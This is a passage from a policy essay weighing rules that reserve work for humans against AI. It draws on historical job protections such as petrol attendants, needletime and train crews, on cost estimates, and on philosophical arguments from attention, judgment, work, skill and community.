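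| Disclosure rule | How someone made each item they publish | Other evidence that an unlabelled item came from AI | There are more items to check, and each gives less away |

Staffing rules are the easiest to enforce because an inspector can count a train's crew however good the software becomes. Violations are likely to be caught, so a moderate fine is enough to deter them, although the fine has to rise as automation saves more money.

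A different advantage of rules about legal effect is that the state can often refuse to recognise a result that breaks them. If a company built a system that decided divorces, no registry would record them and the couples would still be married. The company would gain nothing from breaking the rule, so nobody would have to catch it. The same applies to rules that only a licensed pharmacist can dispense a drug or only an elected member can vote on a law.

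The Copyright Office controls which works it registers, but registration depends on how a work was made, which the office usually cannot see. Prize organizers have the same problem. Disclosure rules are even harder to enforce because they apply to millions of items that nobody submits to an office.

How easily a rule can be enforced is a poor guide to what it achieves. Compliance with a rule that requires an official's signature is easy to check, for example, but the official may still approve whatever AI recommends.

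Rule-makers can sometimes assess people in person instead of trying to establish how they produced a text. A university that can't trust admissions essays could interview applicants, or have them write for an hour in a supervised room. It would then learn less about what they can do with a month to think, and applicants who write well but slowly would be at a disadvantage.

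## What earlier protections from machines did, and what they cost

Governments and unions protected work from machines long before AI. Some of these protections preserved jobs for decades, while others only delayed job losses or ended with customers doing the work themselves. Few people measured the effects while the rules were in force, but a change in Oregon's petrol law allowed a fairly good estimate of how much the law had cost buyers.

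### Petrol attendants

New Jersey has forbidden drivers to fill their own tanks since 1949. The law's stated reason is the "fire hazards directly associated with dispensing fuel" (quoted by CBS News, 2025), but commercial rivalry also contributed to the ban. According to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*, Irving Reingold had opened a self-service station in Hackensack and was undercutting his competitors. They tried to intimidate him, and someone shot at the station. When the intimidation failed, they proposed the ban.

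In the late 1960s, nearly half the American states had laws against drivers pumping their own gasoline. Most dropped them as pumps became safer, but New Jersey kept its ban. People now defend it mainly because it is convenient and creates jobs, so an old safety rule now in effect reserves the work for attendants.

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) puts the number of attendants at about 7,000. Rose (2015) reported an older estimate of about 14,000.

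Oregon banned self-service gasoline in 1951 and began allowing it in rural counties in 2018. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo, 2023) compares daily prices from 2016 to 2019 in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, where the ban ended, and in larger counties, where it continued. Ending the ban lowered the price by 4.4 cents a gallon, which saved a household with three drivers about $90 a year. Melo expects a larger effect in cities and in New Jersey, where labour costs more. The Knee Regulatory Research Center notes that Oregon's prices showed no clear change, though other fluctuations might have hidden one. Melo's comparison between counties is better evidence because it removes most of those fluctuations.

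Oregon loosened the rule again in 2023. According to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*, stations in 16 counties may convert up to half their pumps to self-service. They must staff the other half and charge the same price at both, so drivers who serve themselves still help pay for the attendants. The committee chair had agreed to hear the bill only because it required stations to staff half the pumps. "We're not in the business of jobs destruction," she said, according to Reason's *Oregon Partially Repeals Ban on Adults Fueling Their Own Cars*.

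By then, employers were struggling to fill the jobs the ban protected. Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024) reports that Oregon had 200 vacancies for attendants in 2017 and 596 in 2022, and that employers described 93% of the 2022 vacancies as difficult to fill. A month after the 2023 change, one station in Bend reported that 15% to 20% of customers served themselves, and another was still hiring (KTVZ's *‘We’re here to help’*). Protecting these jobs did little for workers who could easily find others, but it would matter more if AI had made other jobs scarce.

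If New Jersey drivers buy 3.5 billion gallons a year and the ban on self-service adds 4.4 cents to each, it costs them roughly $154 million a year, or $22,000 for each of 7,000 attendants. A former head of the state's petrol retailers' association claimed that repeal would save 15 cents a gallon, which would make the cost $75,000 per job. A full-time attendant on $16 an hour earns about $33,000. If the lower estimate is right, the ban is a fairly cheap way to keep someone employed, but at the higher one it costs drivers more than twice what the worker receives.

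Drivers also get a service in return, and most seem to like it. In a June 2026 poll reported in *Fugheddaboudit!* (Antonelli, 2026), 64% of New Jersey voters supported the ban on self-service and 24% opposed it. The ban has kept pumping petrol a paid job. Where self-service replaced attendants, customers took over the pumping without pay.

### Limits on recorded music

From the 1930s to the late 1980s, British radio stations could play records for only a limited number of hours, a system called "needletime". According to *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan 2016), the record companies owned the copyright in their recordings and licensed them to broadcasters through a joint body, Phonographic Performance Limited. The Musicians' Union wanted broadcasters to hire live players, and the companies feared that union members would refuse to make records if the companies licensed broadcasters to play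 them for too many hours. Phonographic Performance Limited's first agreement with the BBC, in 1935, allowed 14 hours of records a week.

Needletime limited the hours of recorded music that broadcasters could play. It didn't directly require anyone to hire musicians, but the union used it to bargain for jobs. In 1964 the BBC agreed to set up a training orchestra for about 65 young players in return for more hours, and the orchestra lasted from 1966 to 1977. In 1981 the BBC guaranteed to spend set amounts on live musicians.

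Limits on needletime made programmes worse for listeners. When the BBC launched its pop station, Radio 1, in 1967, it did not have enough needletime to play records all day, so its own orchestras performed cover versions of the hits and presenters chatted to fill the time. Illegal "pirate" stations, many of them on ships, had been playing records around the clock since 1964. But the shortage of needletime also led the BBC to invite bands, including the Beatles, to record exclusive sessions, many of which might not otherwise exist.

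Former union officials told Cloonan that needletime had kept musicians in work, but their memories are weak evidence of how many jobs it saved. Those jobs were largely in classical music, while many pop musicians wanted more airtime for their records because it helped sell them. The rule therefore favoured some human musicians over others. Even the orchestral jobs were not secure. In 1980 the BBC tried to close five of its eleven orchestras, and it kept three of the five only after a strike.

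A competition inquiry condemned needletime in 1988. Hansard (1988) records that the government agreed to end both needletime and a rule requiring larger discotheques to employ musicians. Ministers also accepted the principle that performers should be paid directly when others use their recordings. Needletime had delayed the loss of some orchestral work for about half a century. After it ended, musicians had to rely more on payment for their recordings than on protected performances.

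American musicians tried to secure jobs more directly. About 22,000 theatre musicians lost their work after sound films arrived in 1927, while recording in Los Angeles created fewer than 200 new jobs, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *125 Years*. In 1937 the union threatened to stop all recording, and radio stations agreed to spend an extra $2 million on staff musicians. By May 1938, 131 stations that had lacked an orchestra had hired one (Wald, in *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*). The following year, the Justice Department warned that agreements to hire "useless" workers broke competition law, and the stations declined to renew the plan.

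Congress went further with the Lea Act of 16 April 1946, which made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed or to limit its use of recordings (U.S. Congress, 1946). Offenders faced up to a year in prison. The union says the Act almost completely eliminated live music from radio. This probably exaggerates the Act's effect, because more than 55% of musical programming already used recordings in a 1942 government survey cited by Wald. The union's president, James Petrillo, won the test case under the Act (Time's *The Pied Piper of Chi*). Congress repealed the Act in 1980 (U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-507* (1980)).

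Outside broadcasting, Congress did much less to stop "featherbedding", the practice of making employers pay for unnecessary work. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in 1953 that Congress had chosen to limit it "but little by law". Kaiser, a lawyer for the musicians' union, pointed out that people use the word only for organised labour, although the idea applies more widely. A profession that lobbies for a licensing rule its clients no longer need does something similar.

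### Train crews and red flags

Diesel locomotives didn't need a fireman to tend a fire, as steam locomotives did. But in 1937, American railway unions won an agreement to keep firemen on most diesels, arguing that a second person in the cab made trains safer. Some states also set minimum crew sizes by law, as Arkansas had done since 1907.

In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrators allowed railways to phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards. Firemen with long service could stay until they retired, which is close to the temporary protection that Gates has in mind for older workers.

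Crew rules could not preserve overall railway employment. The workforce of the large American railways fell by more than half between 1947 and 1970, partly because freight moved to lorries. A crew rule fixes how many people work on a train but not how many trains run. Employers can respond to any staffing rule by doing less of the work it covers.

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, required at least three people to operate a steam-powered road vehicle. One had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people riding or driving horses. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front. In 1896 it exempted light vehicles from that requirement.

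The Act was a safety rule, since heavy engines frightened horses and damaged roads, but it also protected horse-drawn transport from competition. Its main drawback was that it delayed light motor cars, which appeared in the 1880s but had to follow rules written for much heavier machines. It is uncertain how much this held back British manufacturers, because poor roads and good railways also reduced demand. By the 1930s Britain made more cars than any other European country, so the industry evidently recovered. The walker's job existed only because of the Act and disappeared with it.

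### Lobel's case for automation rights

These rules mostly deprived people of money, time or good radio programmes. A rule that keeps out a safer machine could lead to deaths. In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, uses this argument to support what she calls automation rights: a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people.

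She starts from a paradox. The more serious a decision is, the more lawmakers insist on a human, even though serious decisions are where a more accurate system would prevent the most harm. She thinks this happens because lawmakers examine AI's failures in isolation and rarely ask how often people fail at the same task. They should compare AI with people on six points:

- current performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
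- how many people each can serve
- how well each can explain a decision
- how easily others can trace and detect mistakes
- how much each is likely to improve
- who is liable when something goes wrong

Lobel's main example is the California proposal to require human operators in driverless lorries. Supporters presented it both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 lorry drivers. Lobel wants to treat safety and jobs as separate questions. She argues that if the lorries are safer without an operator, the law should allow them, and the government should help displaced drivers through retraining, taxation and welfare. Requiring an operator in that case would protect drivers' jobs by exposing other road users to a higher risk of death.

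Some of her evidence is weaker than this argument. She cites an official figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. The figure counts crashes in which the driver's error was the last failure in a chain of events, so a machine would not necessarily prevent all of them, and it could cause others. She also points out that aircraft separated vertically by only 1,000 feet must use autopilot. That is a good example of a rule that requires a machine, but the pilots stay in the cockpit.

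Lobel's right to AI also needs a different justification from the duty to use it, because a right would let a patient choose a machine, while a duty could forbid the patient to choose a doctor and so reserve the decision for machines. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and she treats this as an irrational bias that current law encourages. But patients who understand the risk may reasonably accept it for themselves. A duty is easier to defend on the road, where one person's choice of a human driver endangers others.

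### The price of a human diagnosis

A medical study offers a way to estimate what people could lose under such a rule. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the study, which the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

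Taken at face value, these results mean that a rule requiring these physicians to diagnose without AI would lead to 47 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 very hard cases and 33 fewer in every 100 emergency cases. Not every wrong diagnosis would cause a death, because doctors may correct it later, and some conditions get better untreated or have no treatment.

One reply is that the cases were simulated. Published cases have a known answer and come from already organised records, while real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and sometimes have nothing wrong with them. A hospital generalist can also refer a difficult patient to a specialist. These differences could shrink the gap considerably, but a 33-point lead on the more typical cases is large and unlikely to disappear entirely in practice.

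Another reply is that patients need someone to be accountable for the diagnosis. This supports making a doctor or hospital legally responsible, but not making the doctor work without the AI. A hospital could be responsible for the AI's mistakes, as it is for faulty equipment.

The best reply is that most rules already let doctors use AI. Suppose a doctor must make the final diagnosis but sees the AI's answer first. The doctor rejects one answer in ten, is no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, and is correct in 36% of the cases where they substitute their own. Together they would be right in about 78% of the hard cases:

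0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 36% = 78.3%

This decision rule produces about 5 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 than the AI alone, compared with 47 fewer for a doctor without the AI. The gap would be smaller, or the rule would even outperform the AI, if the doctor were good at recognising the AI's mistakes.

Lobel's argument is therefore strongest against rules that keep AI out of the work altogether. A decision rule avoids most of the loss in accuracy, but patients still have to pay for the doctor's time and wait for an appointment. People who cannot get an appointment may go undiagnosed if they cannot get a diagnosis from AI.

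### What a household pays

The economic cost of a reservation depends on what else AI makes cheaper. Suppose a household spends 100 a month, including 20 on a service that the law reserves for people. A machine could supply it for 2, so the rule costs the household 18. AI then takes over producing everything else the household buys, and the price of those goods falls from 80 to 20.

| | Before other prices fall | After other prices fall |
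|---|---|---|
| Reserved service | 20 | 20 |
| Everything else | 80 | 20 |
| Total spending | 100 | 40 |
| Reserved service as a share of spending | 20% | 50% |
| Total if a machine supplied the service | 82 | 22 |
| Extra cost of the rule | 18, or 22% | 18, or 82% |

The rule costs the household 18 in both cases, but it raises the household's bills by a far larger percentage once everything else is cheap. If the household still earns 100, it can easily afford this. If AI has also cut its earnings to 40, it spends half its income on the reserved service.

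The same 20 is income for the people who provide the service. Their pay has not changed, but everything else costs a quarter of what it did, so they can buy four times as much of it. As automation spreads, the protected workers can buy more with the same pay, while their customers notice the service's price more and can accurately call it a burden.

Whether society as a whole loses depends on what the workers would otherwise do. If they could produce something worth 15 elsewhere, and a machine could do their current job at a cost of 2, keeping them in that job wastes 13. If AI has left them no other paid work, the rule wastes almost nothing except their free time, and mainly moves money from customers to workers. Reserving jobs therefore wastes less as AI removes the alternatives, which partly answers the usual objection that protected workers should move to more productive jobs.

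### Who pays and who gains

The calculation so far covers only people who still buy the service. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $100 for help with an eviction notice. A lawyer charges $300, and a machine could help for $30. If only lawyers may sell such help, the tenant buys nothing and loses a benefit worth $70, and no lawyer gains. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

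The tenant can still ask a general chatbot, so the loss is greatest where the law requires a professional to do something, such as write a prescription. Rich households pay the higher price, but poor households often go without the service.

Most of the gain from protection goes to people who already hold a licence when machines become competitive. If the profession pays unusually well, more people will compete to enter it, and later entrants may lose some of the extra income to longer training and higher fees. Repeal then hurts people who paid to get in but never received the original windfall. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the "transitional gains trap" in 1975.

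Workers without licences pay the higher prices and get no protection. They include many of the young office and customer-service workers who have lost most from AI so far. Reserving the work of doctors and lawyers would therefore transfer some money from people in insecure jobs to people with high incomes.

### Cash, subsidies and levies

A government could instead let the machine supply the service for 2, tax the household 18 and give the money to the displaced worker. The household would pay the same, and the worker would receive slightly less than before but would have their time free. The tenant could also afford help. A progressive tax would shift more of the cost to rich households, whereas under a reservation the people who pay are those who are ill or in court.

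Cash payments have drawbacks too. The taxes that fund them discourage some useful activity and cost money to collect, and a legislature can cut the payments in any year's budget. A reservation needs no budget, which makes it more durable but also hides its cost. For example, New Jersey's requirement for petrol attendants costs $154 million a year, which the state has never had to vote on as spending.

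A wage subsidy keeps people in work and still lets customers choose. When a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine $10, a subsidy of a little over $10 makes the worker the cheaper option. If the machine's cost falls to $2, the subsidy has to exceed $18, which is almost the whole wage. At that point the government might do better to employ people itself on work that private customers would not pay for. A subsidy is most useful when machines are only slightly cheaper or when workers need a few years to retrain or retire.

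Musicians tried a levy as well as hiring rules. During a recording strike that began in 1942, American record companies agreed to pay royalties into a fund for free public concerts. According to the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), the royalties came to $4.5 million between 1943 and 1947. The fund lasted longer than needletime and the Lea Act, and it supported more than 2,000 free events in the 2018–19 financial year (Music Performance Trust Fund's *Our Mission*).

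The levy paid for live music without limiting how many records people could play. It was less successful at replacing lost careers. Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016) says that the great majority of recipients earned their living outside music, and that recording musicians spent a third of the 1940s on strike. A tax on machines like the one Gates proposes could pay for human work in a similar way, but if the money were spread widely, most recipients would get too little work to live on.

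## The reasons for keeping an activity human

New Jersey's drivers pay for their petrol attendants, and patients' health might suffer if only humans could diagnose them. Anyone who defends such a rule as a reservation needs a reason that would still hold if the machine made no mistakes. There are at least five possible reasons, apart from the political leverage that people get from being needed. To test them, imagine an AI that never errs, costs almost nothing, and is as patient and articulate as anyone could wish. This AI may or may not feel anything, which matters a good deal for one of the five arguments.

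### What the public would reserve

The survey in Friis and Riley's *Performance or Principle* (2025) comes close to this test because it described an imagined AI that was better and cheaper than people. It collected 23,570 ratings of occupations. It also measured moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges and similar officials (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored 2.17.

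Those five occupations suggest at least three reasons. Clergy, childcare workers and therapists work through a relationship, administrative judges rule on other people's rights, and athletes play games that would be pointless if machines played them. Respondents rated one occupation at a time, so the scores would mostly not reflect reasons that concern work in general, such as the dignity of having a job at all.

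The occupations the public resists automating tend to pay more, and their workers are disproportionately White and female. A government that followed these opinions would leave many low-paid workers exposed to automation, although childcare workers are an exception.

Few people want to exclude AI altogether, even from medicine. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% only the AI. In a Johns Hopkins survey of 2,122 adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Such a right would require providers to keep staff available, but people could still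 use AI if they preferred it.

Opposition is firmer in religion and government. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 60% opposed giving it a role in decisions about how to govern the country (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025). Yet 46% would accept at least a small role for AI in mental health support. That is compatible with the high repugnance score for therapists, since a small role is much less than doing the therapist's whole job.

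Some psychologists doubt that the reasons people give are their actual motives. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises research in which most of AI's opponents said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. Attitudes to AI in art, law, chatbots and romance were also correlated, and the researchers infer a single moral stance that people defend with whatever practical argument is available. The researchers also found that people who saw AI in more moral terms used it less, even where it would have helped them.

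A single stance can't explain why the same public scores clergy at 5.91 and file clerks at 2.17. It also isn't irrational to hold a view that good results would not change, since most opponents of torture would say that of their own view. In a follow-up, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, one of the researchers, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), accepts that such a position could be reasonable and asks whether it is in the case of AI. Only a minority of people hold it, but the finding is still a good reason not to treat a poll as an argument.

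### Another person's attention

The argument from relationships runs as follows:

1. In care, friendship and ministry, part of the good is that another person is paying attention to you.
2. An AI can say and do everything an attentive person would, but it cannot supply a person's attention.
3. Replacing the person therefore removes part of the good, however well the AI does the rest.

A nurse who sits with a dying man for an hour gives up time she could have spent on someone else, which can show him that he matters to her. A perfect AI could sit with a million patients at once and give up nothing, so its presence wouldn't show any of them that they matter to anybody. Better performance wouldn't change that, but an AI that really cared about the patient could. The argument would then favour any being that cares, whatever it is made of, and would also count against a bored nurse.

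Religious writers make a similar case. According to Public Square Magazine's *the soul beyond the algorithm*, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) describes human intelligence as relational, meaning that people exercise it by knowing and loving others.

One objection is that AI companions comfort people. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Even in ministry, resistance to AI is weaker than Pew's figure suggests. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that a meaningful share of American Christians consider AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's, although 72% of practising Christians worry about AI replacing their pastors.

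Defenders of the argument can reply that the comfort depends partly on who people think is offering it. In nine studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. AI wrote all the replies, but participants rated them as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference was much larger for replies that expressed shared feeling and care than for those that showed understanding of the problem.

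This is good evidence that people value human attention, but weaker evidence that they need to receive it, because the participants who felt better had been deceived. An AI that lied about being human would apparently comfort people just as well. The dispute is therefore about the first premise, and more experiments on comfort won't settle it. Someone who thinks only the patient's feelings count will reject that premise, while someone who would mind discovering that their friend's letters came from a machine probably accepts it.

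Experiments could show whether artificial company replaces human company. In a 2025 trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Heavier daily users were lonelier and socialised less, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

Most adults can decide for themselves how much of this attention they want, but a baby or someone with advanced dementia, like Gates's father, can't. A care home's manager chooses for them and saves money by choosing the machine, so a legal rule is most needed in these cases. The rule can require a carer to be in the room for an hour a day, but it can't make the carer pay attention.

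### Judgment by people who can be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, set out a different argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019):

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment by the same process.
2. A machine cannot stand trial, go to prison or lose its home.
3. A machine should therefore not pass judgment on people, even if it judges more accurately than they do.

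The jury is the clearest example, because jurors live under the law they apply and any of them could one day be a defendant.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think judges should be vulnerable because citizens who govern themselves should judge one another as equals. That reason doesn't depend on accuracy, so it would apply even if an AI judge were perfect. If the only reason for vulnerability were that the risk makes judges careful, the argument would fail, because a perfect AI would not need that incentive.

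Courts meet the first premise only loosely. A judge who is a citizen by birth can order a deportation but will never face one, and a well-paid official who denies someone housing benefit is unlikely to apply for it. Applied strictly, the premise would disqualify many current human judges. It works better as an ideal that the jury comes close to. It has little bearing on a bank's loan decision, which people don't generally think of as judgment by equals.

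Aziz Huq, of the University of Chicago, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human decisions are also often biased and opaque. He adds that people choose the data and design behind a machine's decision, so human and machine decisions are harder to separate than such a right implies. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality.

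His argument gets stronger as machines improve. Suppose human courts convict 30 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and a perfect AI would convict none. Keeping the courts human would then send those 30 people to prison so that the public can be judged by its equals. They alone would suffer for a benefit that everyone shares, and it would be hard to explain to one of them why it was worth it.

A court could avoid much of that harm by requiring humans to convict, but overturning the conviction if the AI found the defendant innocent. With a perfect AI, all 30 would go free. Guilty people whom human juries acquit would still escape punishment, which their victims would resent. The AI could also overrule a human verdict, though only in the defendant's favour. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's concern is strongest where the state punishes someone, and under this arrangement the state could do so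 only if humans had convicted.

### Work and standing

The case for reserving jobs as jobs, whatever they consist of, goes roughly like this:

1. People need esteem, and most get much of it from contributing something that others need.
2. Paid work is the main way adults contribute.
3. A perfect AI would take over most paid work.
4. Governments should therefore keep some of it for people.

The second premise has plenty of support. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of American adults by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 70% of workers considered paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning, and 64% said it was that important to their identity. Among all adults, 65% agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful.

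Some writers also argue that people have a right to work. Campa (2025), in *Human Right to Work and Humanlike AI at Work*, cites Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which lists both a right to work and protection against unemployment. The Declaration doesn't bind governments by itself, but some constitutions contain similar principles, and Italy's opens by calling the country a republic "founded on labour". Campa adds two moral arguments. The first is that people born today cannot live off the land, because someone already owns it, so governments owe them either work or sustenance. The second is that workers helped pay for the schools and laboratories behind the new machines, so it is unjust if the machines only make them worse off.

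Both arguments are persuasive, but they support a claim to a share of the proceeds, not to any particular job. Campa similarly thinks employers "cannot be forced to hire workers they do not need" and recommends new public jobs or a basic income.

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, would welcome the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, because employers control so much of their lives, the rewards are unfair and the jobs are insecure. Without it, people could spend their time on games, art, family and friends. The argument is strongest for work that people would gladly lose, which is not always the work AI takes over first. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of the chatbot Claude at the start of 2025.

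Experiments suggest that jobs give people something that money doesn't. In a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) offered some paid work and gave others the same money without work. The workers' well-being improved much more, and about two-thirds of them were willing to keep working for a while without pay. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner studied a scheme in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl that guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Participants gained not only income and security but also social contact, structure to their days and a sense of being recognised.

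The Austrian jobs existed only because a public agency paid for them, so a job can benefit its holder even if the market wouldn't support it. But nobody in either place worked beside a machine that could finish the day's work in a second. A Lego experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues (2008) gives a hint of how such a machine might affect people. Volunteers earned a little less for each successive figure they built and could stop when they liked. On the same pay scale, they built 10.6 figures on average when the experimenter kept them, but 7.2 when he took each one apart in front of them.

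A legally protected job would probably still give its holder a routine and colleagues after everyone knew that a machine could do it. It is less certain to keep bringing esteem, which seems likely to last where customers value the person, as many do with a carer or a pianist, and to fade where they only want the result, as with a tax return. The argument from attention already covers jobs of the first kind. Jobs of the second kind no longer contribute much that others need, and under the first premise, esteem depends on that contribution.

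The esteem people need may also come from meeting expectations rather than from work itself. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, though their days hardly changed. They were no longer expected to have a job. If most adults stopped working, that expectation might weaken for everyone, which supports Danaher's argument. But this would take years, and a 55-year-old who loses a job next spring will still be expected to work. This is a better reason to protect jobs temporarily than to protect them permanently.

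### Skills that fade

The fourth argument treats human ability as something worth maintaining:

1. People lose skills they don't use, and beginners who never practise don't acquire them.
2. Society needs some people who can do the work without AI.
3. An employer who pays for unaided practice bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others.
4. Some work should therefore stay in human hands.

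The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

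Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists several reasons for caution. The study was observational, the two groups of patients differed, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. However, the fall in the detection rate is more convincing because the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the rate should have risen. The Hospitalist reports that it fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which suggests that they mainly missed less dangerous ones.

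A later three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found instead that doctors who worked with such software kept improving even when it was switched off. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors in it found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without the software, and suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. So it is uncertain how much skill doctors lose and whether the software helps them find invasive cancer.

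Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which the software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 points. The Polish loss, if real, is 6 points when the software is off. If both figures held in one clinic, patients there would benefit overall as long as doctors used the software in more than about 43% of examinations. If the doctors always used it, their loss of unaided skill would matter only if the software stopped working.

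If an AI were perfect, nobody would need the skill to correct it. People would need the skill only if the AI became unavailable because of a power cut, a war or a supplier's decision to withdraw it. That is a reason to keep some skilled people in reserve, but not to keep the whole activity human. The US Federal Aviation Administration took a similar approach in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand regularly. In medicine, regular practice without the AI would give some patients worse care, so simulators are better where they are realistic enough.

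Training new people may be harder than maintaining existing skills. HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’* notes that Canadian job vacancies for people with under three years' experience fell between early 2025 and early 2026, while those for people with five years or more rose. Each firm can hire workers trained elsewhere instead of training its own, until no firm trains anyone.

### Communities built around the work

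In October 2026 the hobbyist website decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its users rebuilt the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. AI agents had become good at this because software can automatically check the rebuilt code against the original game, as "Decompilation on Steroids" (TechSpot, October 2026) explains. The site's explanation for closing was that AI had broken the community side of the work, according to "Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down..." (404 Media, October 2026).

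The argument behind the regret might be put this way:

1. Some activities create a community as well as a product, because people need one another's help.
2. When a machine supplies the product, they need one another less, and the community may break up although nobody wanted it to.
3. The community was worth having.
4. There is therefore a reason to keep the activity human.

The argument passes the test, because a better AI only makes the loss more complete. But it doesn't apply to every hobby. Chess players kept their community because they wanted to play and not merely to know the best move, as Suits's account of games would predict. The decompilers wanted the code as well as each other's company. One closure is also weak evidence, since many volunteer sites close for ordinary reasons. And people who had waited years for a game's code presumably got it sooner.

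It is difficult to see how a legislature could have saved the site, since it would have had to stop strangers from running AI on games they owned and posting the results. The hobbyists could have set up projects that accepted only human work, as a running club excludes bicycles, but some might have found it hard to care about a puzzle that a stranger could solve overnight with AI.

Governments can do more for culture that reaches people through a few large channels. Since the 1990s, France has required that a large share of the songs radio stations play be in French. A similar quota for human-made songs would let listeners hear AI music and still guarantee human musicians an audience, as long as stations could tell the two apart.

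### Which rule each reason supports

The five reasons justify different rules, and none of them justifies reserving everything in its area.

| Reason | Rule it can support | Where it supports no legal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's attention | A staffing rule that guarantees human time to people who cannot choose, or a person on request | Friendship, and services that adults choose for themselves |
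| Judgment by equals | A decision rule for punishment and similar acts of the state | Private decisions such as loans |
| Work and standing | A temporary exclusion or staffing rule for workers who cannot start again | Permanent protection for work whose buyers want only the result |
| Skill | A staffing rule that keeps some trained people in practice | Skills nobody would need if the AI became unavailable |
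| Community and culture | A recognition rule that a group makes for itself, or a quota in broadcasting | Hobbies that outsiders can pursue with AI at home |

The table does not include an ordinary preference for human work because customers who have one can choose human work themselves. At most, they need a rule requiring sellers to disclose whether a human did the work.

### Whether the state should take sides

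Many liberal philosophers, including John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, have held that a state should not impose one view of the good life on citizens who disagree about it. A safety rule respects this principle because nearly everyone wants to avoid injury. A ban on perfect AI therapists violates it, because the state would be putting other people's view of human connection above the judgment of someone who would rather confide in a machine.

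Laws already forbid some trades that people find repugnant. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2026) discusses voluntary trades that people oppose on moral grounds although both sides would gain. Most countries, for instance, forbid the sale of kidneys. But opponents of kidney sales usually argue that poor sellers would suffer, whereas a customer who picks a perfect machine is not obviously harming anyone. Repugnance is a weak reason to forbid another person's choice, even when most people share the feeling.

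The objection is much weaker against a rule that reserves court decisions for humans. The state has to run trials and cannot let each citizen choose between a human and a machine judge, so requiring a human imposes no more on people than requiring a machine would.

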